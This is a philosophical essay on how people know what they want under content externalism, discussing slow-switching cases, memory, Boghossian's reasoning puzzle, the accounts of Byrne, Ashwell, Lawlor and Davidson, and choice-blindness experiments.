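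Ludlow objects that the old content must fade, because on externalism a person's new surroundings determine what she is thinking now. Kraay replies that Burge and Gibbons never accepted that this is true of every thought, and don't have to. A man who longs for the apple tree in his childhood garden is thinking about that tree, whatever trees are around him now. Bernecker, who defended Ludlow's view in 1998, has since accepted that conditions at the time of the original thought help determine what a memory is about.

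Kraay also complains that Ludlow and Burge make empirical claims about memory without scientific evidence. Jay Richardson's *Slow switching and the psychology of memory*, published in *Mind & Language*, defends externalism against the memory argument by drawing on the science of memory, which all parties to the debate had overlooked. It also presents elements of a theory of what episodic memories (memories of particular events in one's own life) represent. Richardson expects this approach to replace purely a priori ones.

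Psychology could settle part of the dispute. It might show, for example, whether the man's answer to his wife depends on a trace that formed on Earth or on something he has since put together from conversations on Twin Earth. But Ludlow could accept that the trace formed on Earth and still say that it is now about twin diamonds. The two sides can agree about everything in the man's brain, so a scientific answer also needs a theory of what gives a trace its content.

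### How exact a memory of a want has to be

So far the question has been whether the recalled content is the original one. Bernecker thinks that it needn't be. Memory processes what it stores, and if people knew their past attitudes only when they could reproduce the content exactly, they would hardly ever know them. On his account, a person knows that she wanted a certain thing only if she meets four conditions:

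1. She justifiably believes that she wanted it.
2. She did have an attitude of some kind at the time, with some content.
3. The original content entails the content she now recalls.
4. The original attitude was wanting, or else it had the same direction of fit as wanting and the same polarity. (An attitude's polarity is positive if it is for something and negative if it is against it.)

Bernecker's main example is someone who came to believe that John F. Kennedy was assassinated and later recalls only having believed that he died of unnatural causes. She has lost information but hasn't added any, and Bernecker says she knows what she believed. He excludes far-fetched entailments by requiring the original and recalled contents to be on the same topic. Given the physical conditions on Earth, Kennedy could not have been assassinated without air molecules moving, but someone who recalls a belief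 about air molecules has not recalled her belief about Kennedy.

A person may also add information by inference. If she believed that Kennedy was assassinated in 1963, she can know, in a loose sense, that she believed that Jacqueline Kennedy became a widow that year. She means that she believed the first claim, and that the second follows from it and the fact that the Kennedys were married.

Suppose a runner wanted to drink water and recalls a week later that she wanted something to drink. Nobody can drink water without drinking something, so she passes the test. If she had wanted a drink of any kind and recalled wanting water, she would have failed it. Both results seem right.

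The test works less well when somebody is going to act on the memory. Anything that would have fulfilled the runner's original want would also fulfil the want she recalls, but the reverse isn't true. Vodka is something to drink, but it would not have given her what she wanted. To make up for the drink she missed, she needs to know that whatever fulfils the want she recalls would have fulfilled the original. If she wanted any drink at all but wrongly recalls wanting water, her memory fails the test but is the safer guide, because a glass of water would have fulfilled her original want.

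Bernecker also lets people weaken a content by adding alternatives. Someone who believed that Kennedy was assassinated can know by inference that she believed he was assassinated or died of natural causes. By the same rule, the runner could know that she had wanted to drink water or bleach. Bernecker might reply, as he does about beliefs, that such a report is true but not very useful. Many people would call the runner's report false, because it implies that she would have accepted bleach.

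Bernecker's standard gives only limited help to the man with the ring. If he wanted a ring with an Earth diamond but recalls wanting one with a twin diamond, he fails the test. But less specific memories are less vulnerable to a switch, so he can still know that he wanted to give his fiancée a ring, or at least a present, as long as those concepts are the same on both planets.

The conditions on attitudes are looser. Someone who hoped for a thing can know her past attitude even if she recalls it as a preference, but someone who wanted a thing doesn't know her past attitude if she recalls disliking it. (Bernecker gives hoping and preferring the direction of fit of belief, which looks like a slip, since he gives desires the opposite one.) When she relies on memory alone, she may recall the attitude as weaker than it was, such as longing as wanting, but not as stronger.

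Intending has the same direction of fit and polarity as wanting. So if a woman wanted to learn Italian and recalls that she intended to, she passes the basic test. But on the usual analysis, which Bernecker follows, an intention consists of a desire for something and a belief that one will bring it about by doing a certain thing. She may have wanted to learn Italian without ever having had such a belief.

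For this reason Bernecker also requires, for knowledge that doesn't rest on inference, that neither attitude be a component of the other. The woman therefore can't know from memory alone that she intended to learn Italian. If she did have a plan, she might infer the intention from something like an old enrolment form. The requirement is sensible because people easily turn a want into an intention in retrospect, as when they say they always meant to visit a friend who has died.

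It doesn't deal with wishing, which presumably also has the same direction of fit and polarity as wanting and isn't obviously a component of it. A woman who had only wished she could speak Italian could therefore count as knowing that she had wanted to learn it, even though she had never wanted to.

Bernecker (2025) raises another problem in *Remembering Memory*, arguing that nobody can tell by reflection alone whether they are remembering something or only seem to be. A woman whose relatives have often told her that she wanted to be a vet when she was seven may vividly picture wanting it, and the picture may feel familiar. This familiarity would be evidence of a real memory only if she had an independent reason to think that memories feel familiar more often than fantasies do. Bernecker thinks memory differs from imagination because the mechanism behind it has the function of tracking the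 truth, but the woman can't observe this mechanism by reflection. She would have the same difficulty even if externalism were false.

### Reasoning with two concepts and one word

If memory preserves the old content, as Burge thinks, the man can know what he wanted, but he may then make mistakes when he reasons from it. Boghossian raised this problem in the 1990s with an example about an opera fan called Peter, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Problem with Critical Reasoning* describes. On Earth, Peter saw Pavarotti swimming in a lake in New Zealand. After a slow switch, he buys albums by Twin Pavarotti without noticing any difference, and one day he reasons as follows:

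1. Pavarotti has swum in Lake Taupo.
2. Yesterday I listened to Pavarotti.
3. So yesterday I listened to someone who has swum in Lake Taupo.

The first line expresses a memory of the man on Earth, and the second expresses a belief about his twin. Peter has equivocated, using one word in two senses as if it had only one. Someone who argues that rivers have banks, banks lend money, and so rivers have something that lends money can find the mistake by thinking about what he means. Peter couldn't find his mistake this way, however long he thought about it. Boghossian regards this as a serious problem for externalists, because we expect a rational person to be able to tell by thinking alone whether his own reasoning is valid.

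Kraay is less worried. In reply to a similar example of Ludlow's, he compares the mistake to that of someone who sees Hesperus and Phosphorus on the same day and concludes that he has seen at least two stars, not knowing that both are Venus. But the stargazer has two names and could notice that he is assuming they belong to different things. Peter has only one name, so nothing prompts him to ask whether he is talking about two people.

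The same thing can happen when a person decides what to do. Suppose that the man with the ring had resolved, while still on Earth, to give his wife a diamond on their twentieth anniversary. On Twin Earth he remembers the resolution, looks into a jeweller's window and thinks:

1. I resolved to give her a diamond.
2. This stone is a diamond.
3. So I can keep my resolution by giving her this stone.

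If his memory has preserved its content, both premises are true and the conclusion is false. A resolution and a belief together give someone a reason to act only if they share a concept, and his don't. He buys the stone and never finds out that he hasn't done what he resolved to do.

His mistake is harmless, but a similar one could do harm. Suppose an American resolved in her twenties never to eat chicory again because it had made her ill. She can't tell chicory and endive apart, and after thirty years of shopping in London she has the British concept of chicory as well as her old one. A waiter offers her a salad of what the British call "endive", which is the plant she knew as "chicory" in Ohio. She reasons that she resolved never to eat chicory, that this isn't chicory, and that she can therefore eat it. She then eats the plant that made her ill, even though each of her premises is true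 in the sense in which she thinks it.

Schiffer, Burge and Goldberg reply that Peter is not referring to two different people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that it may be more natural to take him to mean Twin Pavarotti both times. His reasoning is then valid, but he is wrong to think he remembers Twin Pavarotti swimming in the lake. One could also take him to mean the original Pavarotti both times, so that his memory is true but he is wrong about whom he heard yesterday. This reading would fit better with Burge's view that memory preserves content.

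On either reading, Peter has made a mistake of fact, which anyone might make, rather than a mistake of logic. The same is true of the man in front of the jeweller's window. He misremembers what he resolved if he means twin diamonds throughout, or is wrong about the stone if he means Earth diamonds throughout.

Both readings have a problem. The first makes his memory false even though the original resolution caused it in the normal way. The second makes his belief about the stone false, although he would have been right if the jeweller had simply asked him what it was. It is odd that having just thought of his wife should make him wrong about a stone. Neither reading helps the American, who still eats the wrong salad. The replies show that people in her position needn't be irrational, which Boghossian had questioned, but not that she can rely on her reasoning.

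Parent instead explains Peter's mistake by a false assumption. He allows that Peter has two concepts, but says Peter tacitly assumes they refer to the same man. A rational person can have a false assumption like that through bad luck. Jessica Brown worries about a regress, since Peter would have to interpret the concepts in this assumption too, and that might require a further assumption. Parent thinks the regress may be harmless. Mikkel Gerken avoids it by saying that Peter treats the two concepts as one through a competence that usually leads to the truth, without assuming anything. On Gerken's view Peter has some warrant for his conclusion, whereas on Parent's he apparently has none. François Recanati denies that either use of the name refers determinately to anyone, because Peter is so confused about who is who.

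Robert Stalnaker and Jackman think there is no fact about what Peter means apart from the purposes of the people trying to explain what he does. We might say that he falsely remembers Twin Pavarotti if we want to explain why he greets him like an old friend, and that he truly remembers Pavarotti if we have some other aim. Boghossian objects that this is circular, since it explains the content of one person's mind by what other people attribute to him, and their attributions have content too. Their view is also hard to accept about resolutions, because whether the man has kept his would depend on who was asking and why.

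Other externalists, including Ruth Millikan and Timothy Williamson, reject Boghossian's expectation that people can always tell by reflection alone when two of their thoughts differ in content. They regard it as an illusion inherited from Descartes. Their view is easier to accept about practical reasoning than about logic. When somebody with a dangerous allergy checks a menu, she usually describes the plant to the waiter or shows him a picture, rather than reflecting on her concepts.

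### Wants on paper

Writing a want down may not solve these problems. Nobody then has to remember the want, but the words used to record it can change their meaning over time.

Suppose Burge's patient leaves his savings to research into a cure for arthritis. Twenty years after he signs the will, doctors begin to use "arthritis" for ailments of the muscles as well as the joints, as they do in the other community Burge imagined. A laboratory that studies only muscles then applies to the trustee for money, correctly describing its work as arthritis research by current medical usage.

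If the trustee goes by current usage, she treats the will as Ludlow treats a memory, taking its content from the time when somebody reads it. If she finds out what doctors meant by "arthritis" when the patient signed, she treats it as Burge would. The second approach seems clearly better if she is trying to discover what the patient wanted. He relied on the doctors of his own time, and he could hardly have wanted something because of a later change in vocabulary. He might have wanted the money to go to whatever doctors would one day call "arthritis", but that would be an unusual wish, and one would expect him to say so.

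If doctors learned that the joint inflammation in arthritis was a symptom of a blood disorder, they would understand the disease better, but the word "arthritis" could keep its meaning. Research into the blood disorder might then be what the patient wanted to pay for, even though he had never heard of the disorder. The trustee may find it hard to tell, however, whether doctors have discovered something about arthritis or have started to use the word differently.

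The trustee has one advantage over the traveller. He can't compare his old concept with his new one by introspection, but she can look up the old usage in a medical dictionary. Bernecker points out that remembering a past attitude requires being in a state which that attitude caused, but knowing about it does not. So a trustee can know what a patient wanted even if she never met him. If he were still alive and had picked up the new meaning without noticing, she might know better than he did what he used to want.

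Standing instructions are harder still, because the person who gave them is alive and may have changed. Suppose another American, before leaving Ohio for London, asked a seed merchant to send her a packet of chicory seed every March. Decades later she still lives in London, and a British firm has taken over the business. It now sends her what the British call "chicory", which is not what she asked for. But it may be what she wants now, if she has come to use the word as her neighbours do.

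If she signs a renewal form every year, the latest form presumably expresses what she wanted when she signed it. If the order continues without a new form, the firm can learn from old catalogues what she wanted in Ohio, but it has no evidence that she still wants it.

Sometimes a person can fulfil a written want without deciding what the words mean. Research into inflamed joints is arthritis research in both the old and new senses, so the trustee can fund that and turn the muscle laboratory away. The seed merchant can't do the same, because neither plant is chicory in both senses. He must send a packet of each, or write and ask her which plant she means, preferably enclosing a picture.

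## How a person can tell that she wants something

When the seed merchant writes to ask the American which plant she means, he assumes that she wants one of them, but she might not. She may have renewed the order out of habit, or because she thinks that someone with a garden ought to grow her own salad. Burge's proof doesn't help her tell whether she does want one, because it covers only what she is thinking. Gibbons admits that he can't explain how people know which attitude they have.

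Philosophers disagree about how she could find out. She might consider whether growing the plant would be good, notice whether she feels drawn to it, or infer her desires from the thoughts and images that keep occurring to her. Or she might have an inner mechanism that detects her desires directly. Any method has to work even though people often don't want what they think is good, such as flossing, and often want what they think is bad, such as a fourth glass of wine.

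### Looking at the thing wanted

Gareth Evans observed that if somebody asked him whether he thought there would be a third world war, he would think about the world rather than himself, considering the same facts as if the question were whether there would be one. Byrne, in *Knowing What I Want*, turns this into the rule that if something is the case, you should believe that you believe it. A person who follows this rule can hardly be wrong about what she believes, because she has to believe something before she can reason from it.

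Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich thought no such method could work for desires because they saw no way to recast "What do you want to do?" as a question about the world. Byrne thinks he has found a way to do this. In his example, a friend asks him whether he wants to go to a sushi bar across town or an Indian restaurant across the street. He thinks about the food, the décor and the bother of getting across town, decides the Indian restaurant is the best option, and replies that he wants to go there.

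He can't simply conclude that he wants whatever is best, though. He may also want sushi, and be happy to have it if the Indian restaurant is closed. And sometimes he doesn't want the best option at all. Perhaps he dislikes the food and the company, but going is best because his companion will refuse to publish his poetry if he stays at home. Byrne's rule is therefore that if doing something is a *desirable* option, you should believe that you want to do it. By "desirable" Byrne means pleasant, excellent or delectable on the whole, not just good in some respect.

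Byrne's own hardest case is a man lying miserably on a sofa. The man knows that a bike ride by the river would be lovely and would cheer him up, but he doesn't want to go. If he followed Byrne's rule, he would falsely believe that he wants to go. Byrne accepts that the rule for desires is only "practically self-verifying", meaning that it usually gives people true beliefs, because they usually want what they think is desirable.

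He also explains why the man doesn't wrongly conclude that he wants to cycle. The man knows that he intends to stay on the sofa, that he can't cycle if he does, and that staying there is neither desirable nor better than cycling. If he wanted to go, nothing would stop him.

This explanation depends on the man having no good reason to stay on the sofa. Suppose instead that he is enjoying a film. He knows that a ride would be pleasant too, but he has no inclination to go, either now or when the film ends. Staying on the sofa is now desirable, so Byrne's exception doesn't apply, and by the rule the man should conclude that he wants to go cycling. Byrne says that his exception is only one way of blocking the inference, so he could add another. But it is hard to see what other exception would work unless the man can already tell that the ride doesn't attract him.

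*Judgment Internalism* defends a similar method with the example of a hotel breakfast. A guest compares the fruit, cereal, toast and porridge, and learns which she wants most by deciding which would be best. The paper argues that this works because anyone who judges something good either has some desire for it or is practically irrational, for example through depression or weakness of will. If so, the method is least reliable for depressed people, who may have more reason than most to wonder what they want. The man with the film may also be a counterexample, since he doesn't seem irrational.

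Wants that a person disapproves of seem to cause Byrne less trouble. A fourth glass of wine may be a bad idea and still be pleasant, so the drinker can conclude that she wants it. But Byrne adds a second rule, that if something is undesirable, you should believe that you *don't* want it. St Augustine confessed that he stole some pears because stealing them was bad, when he could have got better ones by more acceptable means. By the second rule, he should have concluded that he didn't want to steal them.

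Byrne could answer that Augustine found wrongdoing exciting, which made the theft desirable in one sense. But "desirable" might then mean no more than "desired", in which case Augustine would have to know what he wanted before he could apply the rule. Byrne replies to that sort of objection that people seldom count their own desires among their reasons for doing something. Someone deciding whether to join a discussion in the department lounge considers whether the others will applaud or whether he will embarrass himself, not whether he wants to join in. That seems right about the lounge, but less convincing about a man who can name nothing good in what he is about to do.

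### Attending to oneself

Lauren Ashwell argues in *Knowing Our Desires* that people can't learn what they want just by looking outward. She criticizes an earlier version of Byrne's view, on which a person could conclude that she wants something if it is good in some way. Ashwell says that burning her family photographs would keep her warm on a cold night, but she knows that she doesn't want to burn them. Byrne's newer rule avoids this counterexample, since burning the photographs is hardly desirable on the whole.

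Her diagnosis still applies to the newer rule. Some ways of coming to believe that something is good don't produce a desire for it. A person's dentist tells her that flossing is desirable, and she believes him, but flossing doesn't look attractive to her. Or she remembers how good an old hobby used to seem and believes that it is as worthwhile as ever, though it no longer appeals to her. Another glass of wine, by contrast, looks attractive even when she has good evidence that it would be a mistake.

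This suggests a better outward-looking method. A person could notice whether something *looks* desirable, rather than ask whether it is. A chocolate cake, for example, can look tasty as well as brown. The man with the film would then have no difficulty, because the bike ride doesn't look attractive to him, even though he knows it would be pleasant.

Ashwell thinks that even this method isn't enough, partly because liking something differs from wanting it. Research by Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson suggests that separate physical systems are responsible for the two, so a person might find something attractive without feeling any motivation to get it. She would probably know that she lacked the motivation, but she couldn't have learned this from how the thing looked to her.

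Her other reason comes from research on small children. By about the age of two and a half, they understand that different people want different things, but until after three they often assume that other people share their beliefs. If children learned what they wanted from how desirable things looked, as they learn that a ball is red, they would probably think that everyone wanted the same things. Ashwell concludes that a person has to keep "one eye" on herself and notice whether she feels an inner push or pull.

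Peterson (2017), in *A Puzzle about Desire*, gives this feeling a more central place and calls it attraction. On a common view, a desire is only a disposition, so to want a glass of Syrah is to be disposed to get one if, for instance, you believe some is within reach. But Peterson agrees with Brie Gertler that people have no private way of knowing how they would behave in various circumstances. They would have to judge from their past behavior, as anyone else could.

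A man stranded in the Nevada desert who has run out of water doesn't have to watch what he does to know that he wants a drink. Peterson infers that not all desires are dispositions, and that people know some of their desires by feeling attracted to what they want.

Thirst in a desert is an easy case for the view that a person can tell what she wants by feeling a pull towards it. A harder case is a man who has wanted for twenty years to retire to Cornwall. He feels no pull towards it on most days, but can tell his wife that he wants to go as soon as she asks. Perhaps her question brings the feeling on. A pull can also mislead, as when someone standing on a cliff feels drawn to the edge but has no desire to jump. She has to decide what the feeling means, and she can't do that from the feeling alone.

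### Inferring the want from its effects

Lawlor (2009), in *Knowing What One Wants*, thinks that people often discover their desires by working out what causes the things that go through their minds. Her example is Katherine, who is standing by her small son's crib when she hears the words "have another" in her head. She can't tell whether this is the answer to a question she has been considering or the question itself.

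Over the following weeks, Katherine lingers over the memory of holding a newborn as she puts away clothes her son has outgrown. When an acquaintance says she is pregnant, Katherine feels something that could be envy. She asks herself why she keeps coming back to this, and the best explanation may be that she wants another child. She can also test this by imagining the night feeds and noticing how she reacts, or by keeping the baby clothes for a while to see whether that feels right.

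This method works much the same whether or not Katherine approves of the want. She might believe that a sibling would be good for her son but feel no enthusiasm when she imagines one, or she might long for a baby that she thinks the family can't afford. Lawlor distinguishes knowing what one wants from knowing what *to* want, and objects to Richard Moran's view that people ordinarily know a desire by making up their minds about it. Augustine could likewise have noticed how often he thought about the pears, whether or not he approved of stealing them.

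It is hard to know when to stop looking for an answer. Katherine may say "I want another child" and feel at ease, but Lawlor admits that this proves little. Some people find uncertainty so unpleasant that they cling to the first answer that comes to them, while others never feel sure of any answer. Lawlor offers two signs of success, neither conclusive. The desire should explain why Katherine has been having these thoughts, and once she recognizes it, her thoughts should change from "do I want this?" to "how might we?"

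The change in Katherine's thoughts helps to distinguish a want from a wish. A woman who only wishes for another child may enjoy imagining one as much as Katherine does, but she is less likely to start counting bedrooms. Still, someone who has talked herself into wanting a child, or into thinking that she does, might count bedrooms too.

Katherine might also be wrong about what she wants. Lawlor imagines her noticing that every baby she pictures is just like the son she already has, and concluding that she really wants to have *him* all over again. If so, she at first misjudged the content of her want, even though she had not been moved to another planet and did not defer to an expert about the word "child". People can therefore misjudge the contents of their desires for ordinary reasons.

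Lawlor doesn't claim that people always infer what they want. Someone with flu who wants a cool drink seems to know it without making any inference she is aware of. Byrne also allows that looking at what is desirable isn't the only method. So both accounts could be true, of different desires or of the same desire on different days, though each author thinks their own method is common.

### A mechanism that detects desires

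The oldest of these ideas is that people perceive their own minds. John Locke thought they did so with something very like a sense, which he called "internal Sense". In modern versions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a monitoring mechanism in the mind takes a mental state as input and produces a representation of it. A woman's desire for a drink thus causes her to believe that she wants one.

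If people have such a mechanism, neither kind of disagreement between wanting and approving should confuse them. The mechanism should find no desire to cycle in the man on the sofa, and it should have detected Augustine's desire to steal, whatever he thought of it. But this follows only because we have assumed that the mechanism can recognize a desire, without explaining how.

Boghossian's point that nobody can tell what a thought causes just by inspecting it applies to attitudes too. Wanting lemonade partly means being ready to go to the fridge if one thinks there is some there, and being pleased at the prospect of drinking it. One reply is that we can recognize something without detecting what makes it the kind of thing it is. Someone can recognize a poisonous mushroom by its colour, even though what makes it poisonous is what it would do to her if she ate it. The reply works only if desires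 have a reliable mark, as some poisonous mushrooms do, and Peterson's attraction is one candidate.

Byrne has a different objection. If people knew their sensations through a special scanner but knew their beliefs by looking at the world, the scanner could break down on its own. A person with a broken scanner would know what she believed, but she could only infer that her shin probably itched from noticing that she was scratching it. Byrne says there seem to be no such people. Sydney Shoemaker goes further and argues that a rational creature *couldn't* be blind to its own mind in this way. Amy Kind has pointed out that even if Shoemaker is right that rational creatures always know their own minds, they might still know them through an inner sense.

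Katherine's case is harder to explain. If she has a mechanism that detects desires, it is strange that she needs weeks of memories and experiments to discover this one. A defender could say that the mechanism detects only simple or strong desires, and that people have to infer the rest.

David Armstrong, who defended the idea of an inner scanner, accepted that such a scanner could in principle be connected to somebody else's mind. If he was right, a person has peculiar access to her wants only because of how she is wired. Nobody else can now use her method to learn what she wants, but somebody could if the wiring were different.

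### Which concept the report uses

These accounts have different consequences for someone who has been through a slow switch, though none of them is about travellers to Twin Earth. Suppose the woman with the diamond brooch has kept both concepts and still wants to leave her daughter Earth diamonds. When her solicitor asks what she wants to leave, she has to find out.

If she has an inner sense, her answer will probably be right. Nichols, Stich and Alvin Goldman think that this sense "redeploys" the content of the state it detects, reusing it in the belief it produces. Gibbons's reply to the slow-switching argument requires this sort of process, though the inner sense also identifies the attitude.

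Byrne's method is less secure. The woman considers whether leaving her daughter a diamond brooch would be desirable, decides that it would, and concludes that she wants to leave her one. Her conclusion uses the same concept as her judgment about what is desirable, and she may have formed that judgment while thinking about the local stones. If so, she would make the same mistake as when she inferred her want from what the solicitor told her about other mothers.

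This is a special case of an objection that Nishi Shah and David Velleman make to the outward-looking method for beliefs. When a person asks herself whether something is true, she may form a new belief instead of discovering what she already believed.

Byrne has a partial answer. He says that when people have wanted something for some time, the fact that it is the best option often comes to mind, and they conclude from this that they want it. If the woman recalls deciding years ago that a diamond brooch would be the best thing to leave, and memory preserves content as Burge thinks it does, she will use her old concept and be right. The difficulty doesn't arise for a man who makes up his mind in the jeweller's shop, because his desire and his report come from the same judgment and so share its concept.

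The woman would feel the same pull whichever mineral she wanted, so the feeling can show her only that she wants something. Her report of what she wants depends on the thought that goes with the pull. If the thought is part of her old desire, her report will be about Earth diamonds. But if she thinks of the solicitor's "diamonds" first and then checks how she feels, she will probably feel drawn to those too, because she can't tell them apart from Earth diamonds.

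Lawlor's method is the most vulnerable to a switch. Suppose the woman keeps picturing her daughter with a sparkling brooch on her coat. The picture does not determine which mineral the stones are. To infer a desire from it, she has to describe what she is picturing, and she is likely to use her everyday concept. Lawlor could say that a careful explanation would include where the picture came from. If the woman remembers that it is her own mother's brooch, she can say that she wants to leave her daughter one like *that*, without using the word "diamond".

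The American in London could do the same. If she keeps imagining the leaves that grew in the garden behind her parents' house in Ohio, she can tell the merchant that she wants whatever those were.

A person who has never been switched has only one concept of diamond, so she can use any of these methods without this risk, though she may still be wrong about whether she wants diamonds.

### Experiments on attitudes and reasons

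Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments and choices. According to the paper, when people explain why they did something, they rely on theories about what would plausibly cause a person to do it. Their explanations are sometimes correct because these theories are sometimes correct, not because people have observed the causes in themselves.

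Part of their evidence came from earlier experiments by other psychologists. In one, Philip Zimbardo and colleagues asked people to repeat a learning task with painful electric shocks. Some participants were given a good reason for repeating it, while others were told only that the experimenter was more or less curious to see what would happen. The second group learned better the next time, and their skin reacted less to the shocks. The usual explanation is that they justified continuing by deciding the shocks weren't so bad, but they did not report significantly less pain than the other group.

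In an experiment by Stuart Valins and Alice Ray, people who were afraid of snakes looked at slides while listening to what they believed was their own heartbeat. The sounds sped up at slides that warned of a shock, but not at slides of snakes. Afterwards these people went closer to a live boa constrictor than people who had heard the same sounds but knew they were meaningless. Yet when the researchers asked them how frightened of snakes they were, their answers showed no sign that their fear had lessened.

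Nisbett and Wilson reviewed many such studies and found that in most of them people's behaviour or bodily reactions changed, but what they said about their feelings and motives did not. This would show that people were wrong about their own attitudes only if their behaviour was a better measure of those attitudes than what they said. For example, someone who goes closer to a snake than before may be just as frightened but a little braver.

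Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell's 1970 study avoids this problem because it compared what people said at two different times. Participants wrote essays against their own opinions, and those who believed they had freely chosen to do so tended to move towards the view they had defended. When Bem and McConnell asked what they had thought a week earlier, they gave their new opinion as the old one. Their attitudes had changed without their noticing, as the traveller's concepts do, but they were still thinking about the same topic.

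In the paper's best-known experiment, shoppers chose between identical stockings and said the ones they preferred were better made. The stockings' position on the display apparently explained the preference. The shoppers were wrong about *why* they preferred the ones they did, but the result gives no reason to think they were wrong about which ones they preferred.

Critics have questioned both the evidence and the conclusion. Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, called the review of earlier research selective and argued that the data don't hold up when analyzed for demand characteristics, cues about how the experimenter expects participants to respond. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that researchers have confused the causes of a decision with the process of deciding. On that view, a shopper could know by introspection how she decided without knowing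 what had influenced her. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wilson himself conceded in 2002 that people have privileged access to the causes of their responses when those causes are conscious.

Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, complained that no experimental programme had continued the work of the very widely cited 1977 paper. They had devised a method to remedy this. In the original experiment, reported in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome in a simple decision task* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005), they showed each of 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair.

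On three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph that the person had *not* chosen, and asked why she had chosen it. Participants noticed the swap immediately in 46 of the 354 such trials, or 13 per cent. The figure rises to at most 26 per cent if we include those who said in an interview afterwards that they had noticed something. People noticed more often when they had unlimited time to choose. The similarity of the two faces made no difference.

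Most participants therefore gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made. Raters who didn't know which explanations followed an exchange found these just as confident, detailed and emotional as explanations of real choices. Some participants mentioned features that only the wrong face had, such as dark hair when they had actually chosen a blonde. But a few gave what must have been their original reason. For instance, they said they had chosen a solemn face for its smile.

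Johansson and colleagues call this effect choice blindness. Johansson told the British Psychological Society's research digest that interviews afterwards confirmed that the effect was real, which suggests that people had not simply noticed the exchange and been too polite to mention it. McLaughlin and Somerville (2013) extended the method to financial choices in *Choice blindness in financial decision making*. They report that earlier studies had found the effect even after taking account of attention, engagement with the task and social pressure.

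The experiment shows that people can be badly wrong about a preference they expressed a few seconds ago, and about their reasons for it. It is weaker evidence that they are wrong about what they prefer now. A participant holding the second photograph may have come to like it better, or may never have had much of a preference. Johansson and colleagues say that the experiment doesn't reveal the mechanism.

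Byrne's and Lawlor's methods would each lead to this kind of mistake, giving the participant a plausible answer about the wrong woman. Using Byrne's method, she would look at the face in front of her, find that the dark hair is attractive, and conclude that she prefers this woman. Using Lawlor's, she would ask why she is holding this photograph, and a preference for it would seem the obvious cause.

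People would make these mistakes even if content externalism were false and the contents of their attitudes depended only on what was inside them. The shoppers would still praise the quality of identical stockings, and participants would still defend the wrong photograph. Peterson similarly says that the puzzle of how people know their dispositions arises even for someone who thinks that all content is internal.

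The participants' mistakes are also easier to correct than the traveller's. If the experimenter put the two photographs side by side, the participant could see that one woman was blonde and the other dark-haired. The traveller would need a mineralogist to tell an Earth diamond from a twin diamond, even with the two side by side.

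## Authority that does not depend on better evidence

The people who defended the wrong photograph were unreliable about their own preferences. If a person's word about what she wants has special authority only because she is the most reliable source, experiments like that should weaken that authority. But some philosophers think it has a different basis.

In *First Person Authority*, Donald Davidson points out that we treat a person's reports of her own attitudes differently from eyewitness reports. We stop trusting an eyewitness once we learn that she is short-sighted or prejudiced, but a person keeps a special claim to be right about her beliefs and desires even after somebody shows that she was wrong about one of them. Davidson also thinks we can't explain this authority by saying that people need no evidence to report their attitudes, because claims based on no evidence are not generally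 more likely to be true than claims based on some.

### What an interpreter has to assume

Davidson's own explanation starts from how people understand each other's speech. He argues roughly as follows, using a belief as his example:

1. A speaker says "Wagner died happy", and both she and her hearer know that she holds this sentence true.
2. If she also knows what the sentence means, she knows what she believes. Her hearer may not, because he could misunderstand it.
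3. He has to work out what she means from clues, such as her other remarks, her background and what is going on around her. She doesn't interpret herself in this way.
4. He can't interpret her at all unless he assumes that she generally uses her words correctly, since the things that regularly prompt her to use a word give it its meaning.
5. So he must presume that she knows what she means, and therefore what she believes.

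Suppose a stranger who shares no language with you says "gub" whenever somebody brings water. You might guess that "gub" means water, or a drink. You couldn't sensibly guess that it means fire and that she misapplies it every time, because nothing would then make it mean fire. Davidson intends his explanation to cover desires too. If the stranger wants a sentence about water to come true and knows what the sentence means, she knows what she wants.

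This presumption holds throughout a slow switch. When the man who wants a diamond necklace first arrives on Twin Earth, he is wrong to call the local stones "diamonds", but he is right about what he means and wants. After those stones have prompted him to use the word for years, it means twin diamonds. A hearer never has reason, at any stage, to think that he is generally misusing it.

In *Knowing One's Own Mind*, Davidson discusses an argument much like Boghossian's comparison with coins that differ only in where they were minted. A sunburn is a condition of the skin, but it is a sunburn only if the sun caused it, so a doctor who could examine only the skin couldn't tell it from a similar burn with another cause. Likewise, the argument goes, a person who could examine only her own mind couldn't tell which liquid she wanted. Davidson replies that this comparison treats a desire as an object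 in front of the mind that the person has to identify by looking, and he thinks there are no such objects.

Davidson also rejects Burge's view of deference. He once thought that only calcium deposits caused arthritis, and so that gout wasn't a form of it. Burge would say that Davidson and a better-informed friend still believed the same thing when each said that Carl had arthritis. Davidson thinks that their beliefs differed, because the content of a belief depends on what else the person believes. He can therefore say that Perry Smith, who used "ineffable" for the unexpected, knew what he meant. But his view doesn't easily fit the case of the patient who left his savings to research into arthritis, since that patient wanted doctors to settle what arthritis was.

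The explanation has a more serious gap when it is applied to wants. Davidson assumes that the speaker and the hearer both know that the speaker holds the sentence true, because he doesn't want to explain one difference between them by assuming another. For a want, the matching assumption is that both already know the speaker wants the sentence to come true. But if a woman says she wants to learn Italian, her husband may understand her perfectly and still wonder whether she only wishes for it. Davidson has explained why her husband should presume that she is right about the content of her attitude, which is what externalism threatened, but not why he should presume that she is right about its being a want.

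Even for content, the presumption has limits. The woman who wanted to leave her daughter a diamond brooch may know exactly what "diamond" means when she talks to her solicitor on Twin Earth, but her words may not express the desire she brought from Earth.

### Taking a person's word by default

A simpler view is that this authority comes from social practice. Some philosophers attribute this view to Wittgenstein, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Crispin Wright for it. Part of understanding the word "want" is knowing to accept "I want the soup" unless there is a reason not to. A waiter who demanded evidence from every diner would not have learned how the word works, much as someone who moved a bishop sideways would not have learned chess. If this view is right, we can explain the diner's authority without finding anything that the diner has observed and the waiter hasn't.

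The practice could continue unchanged through any number of slow switches, because it doesn't require anyone to know about their surroundings. But hearers can still misunderstand the reports they accept, as the solicitor did in the case of the brooch.

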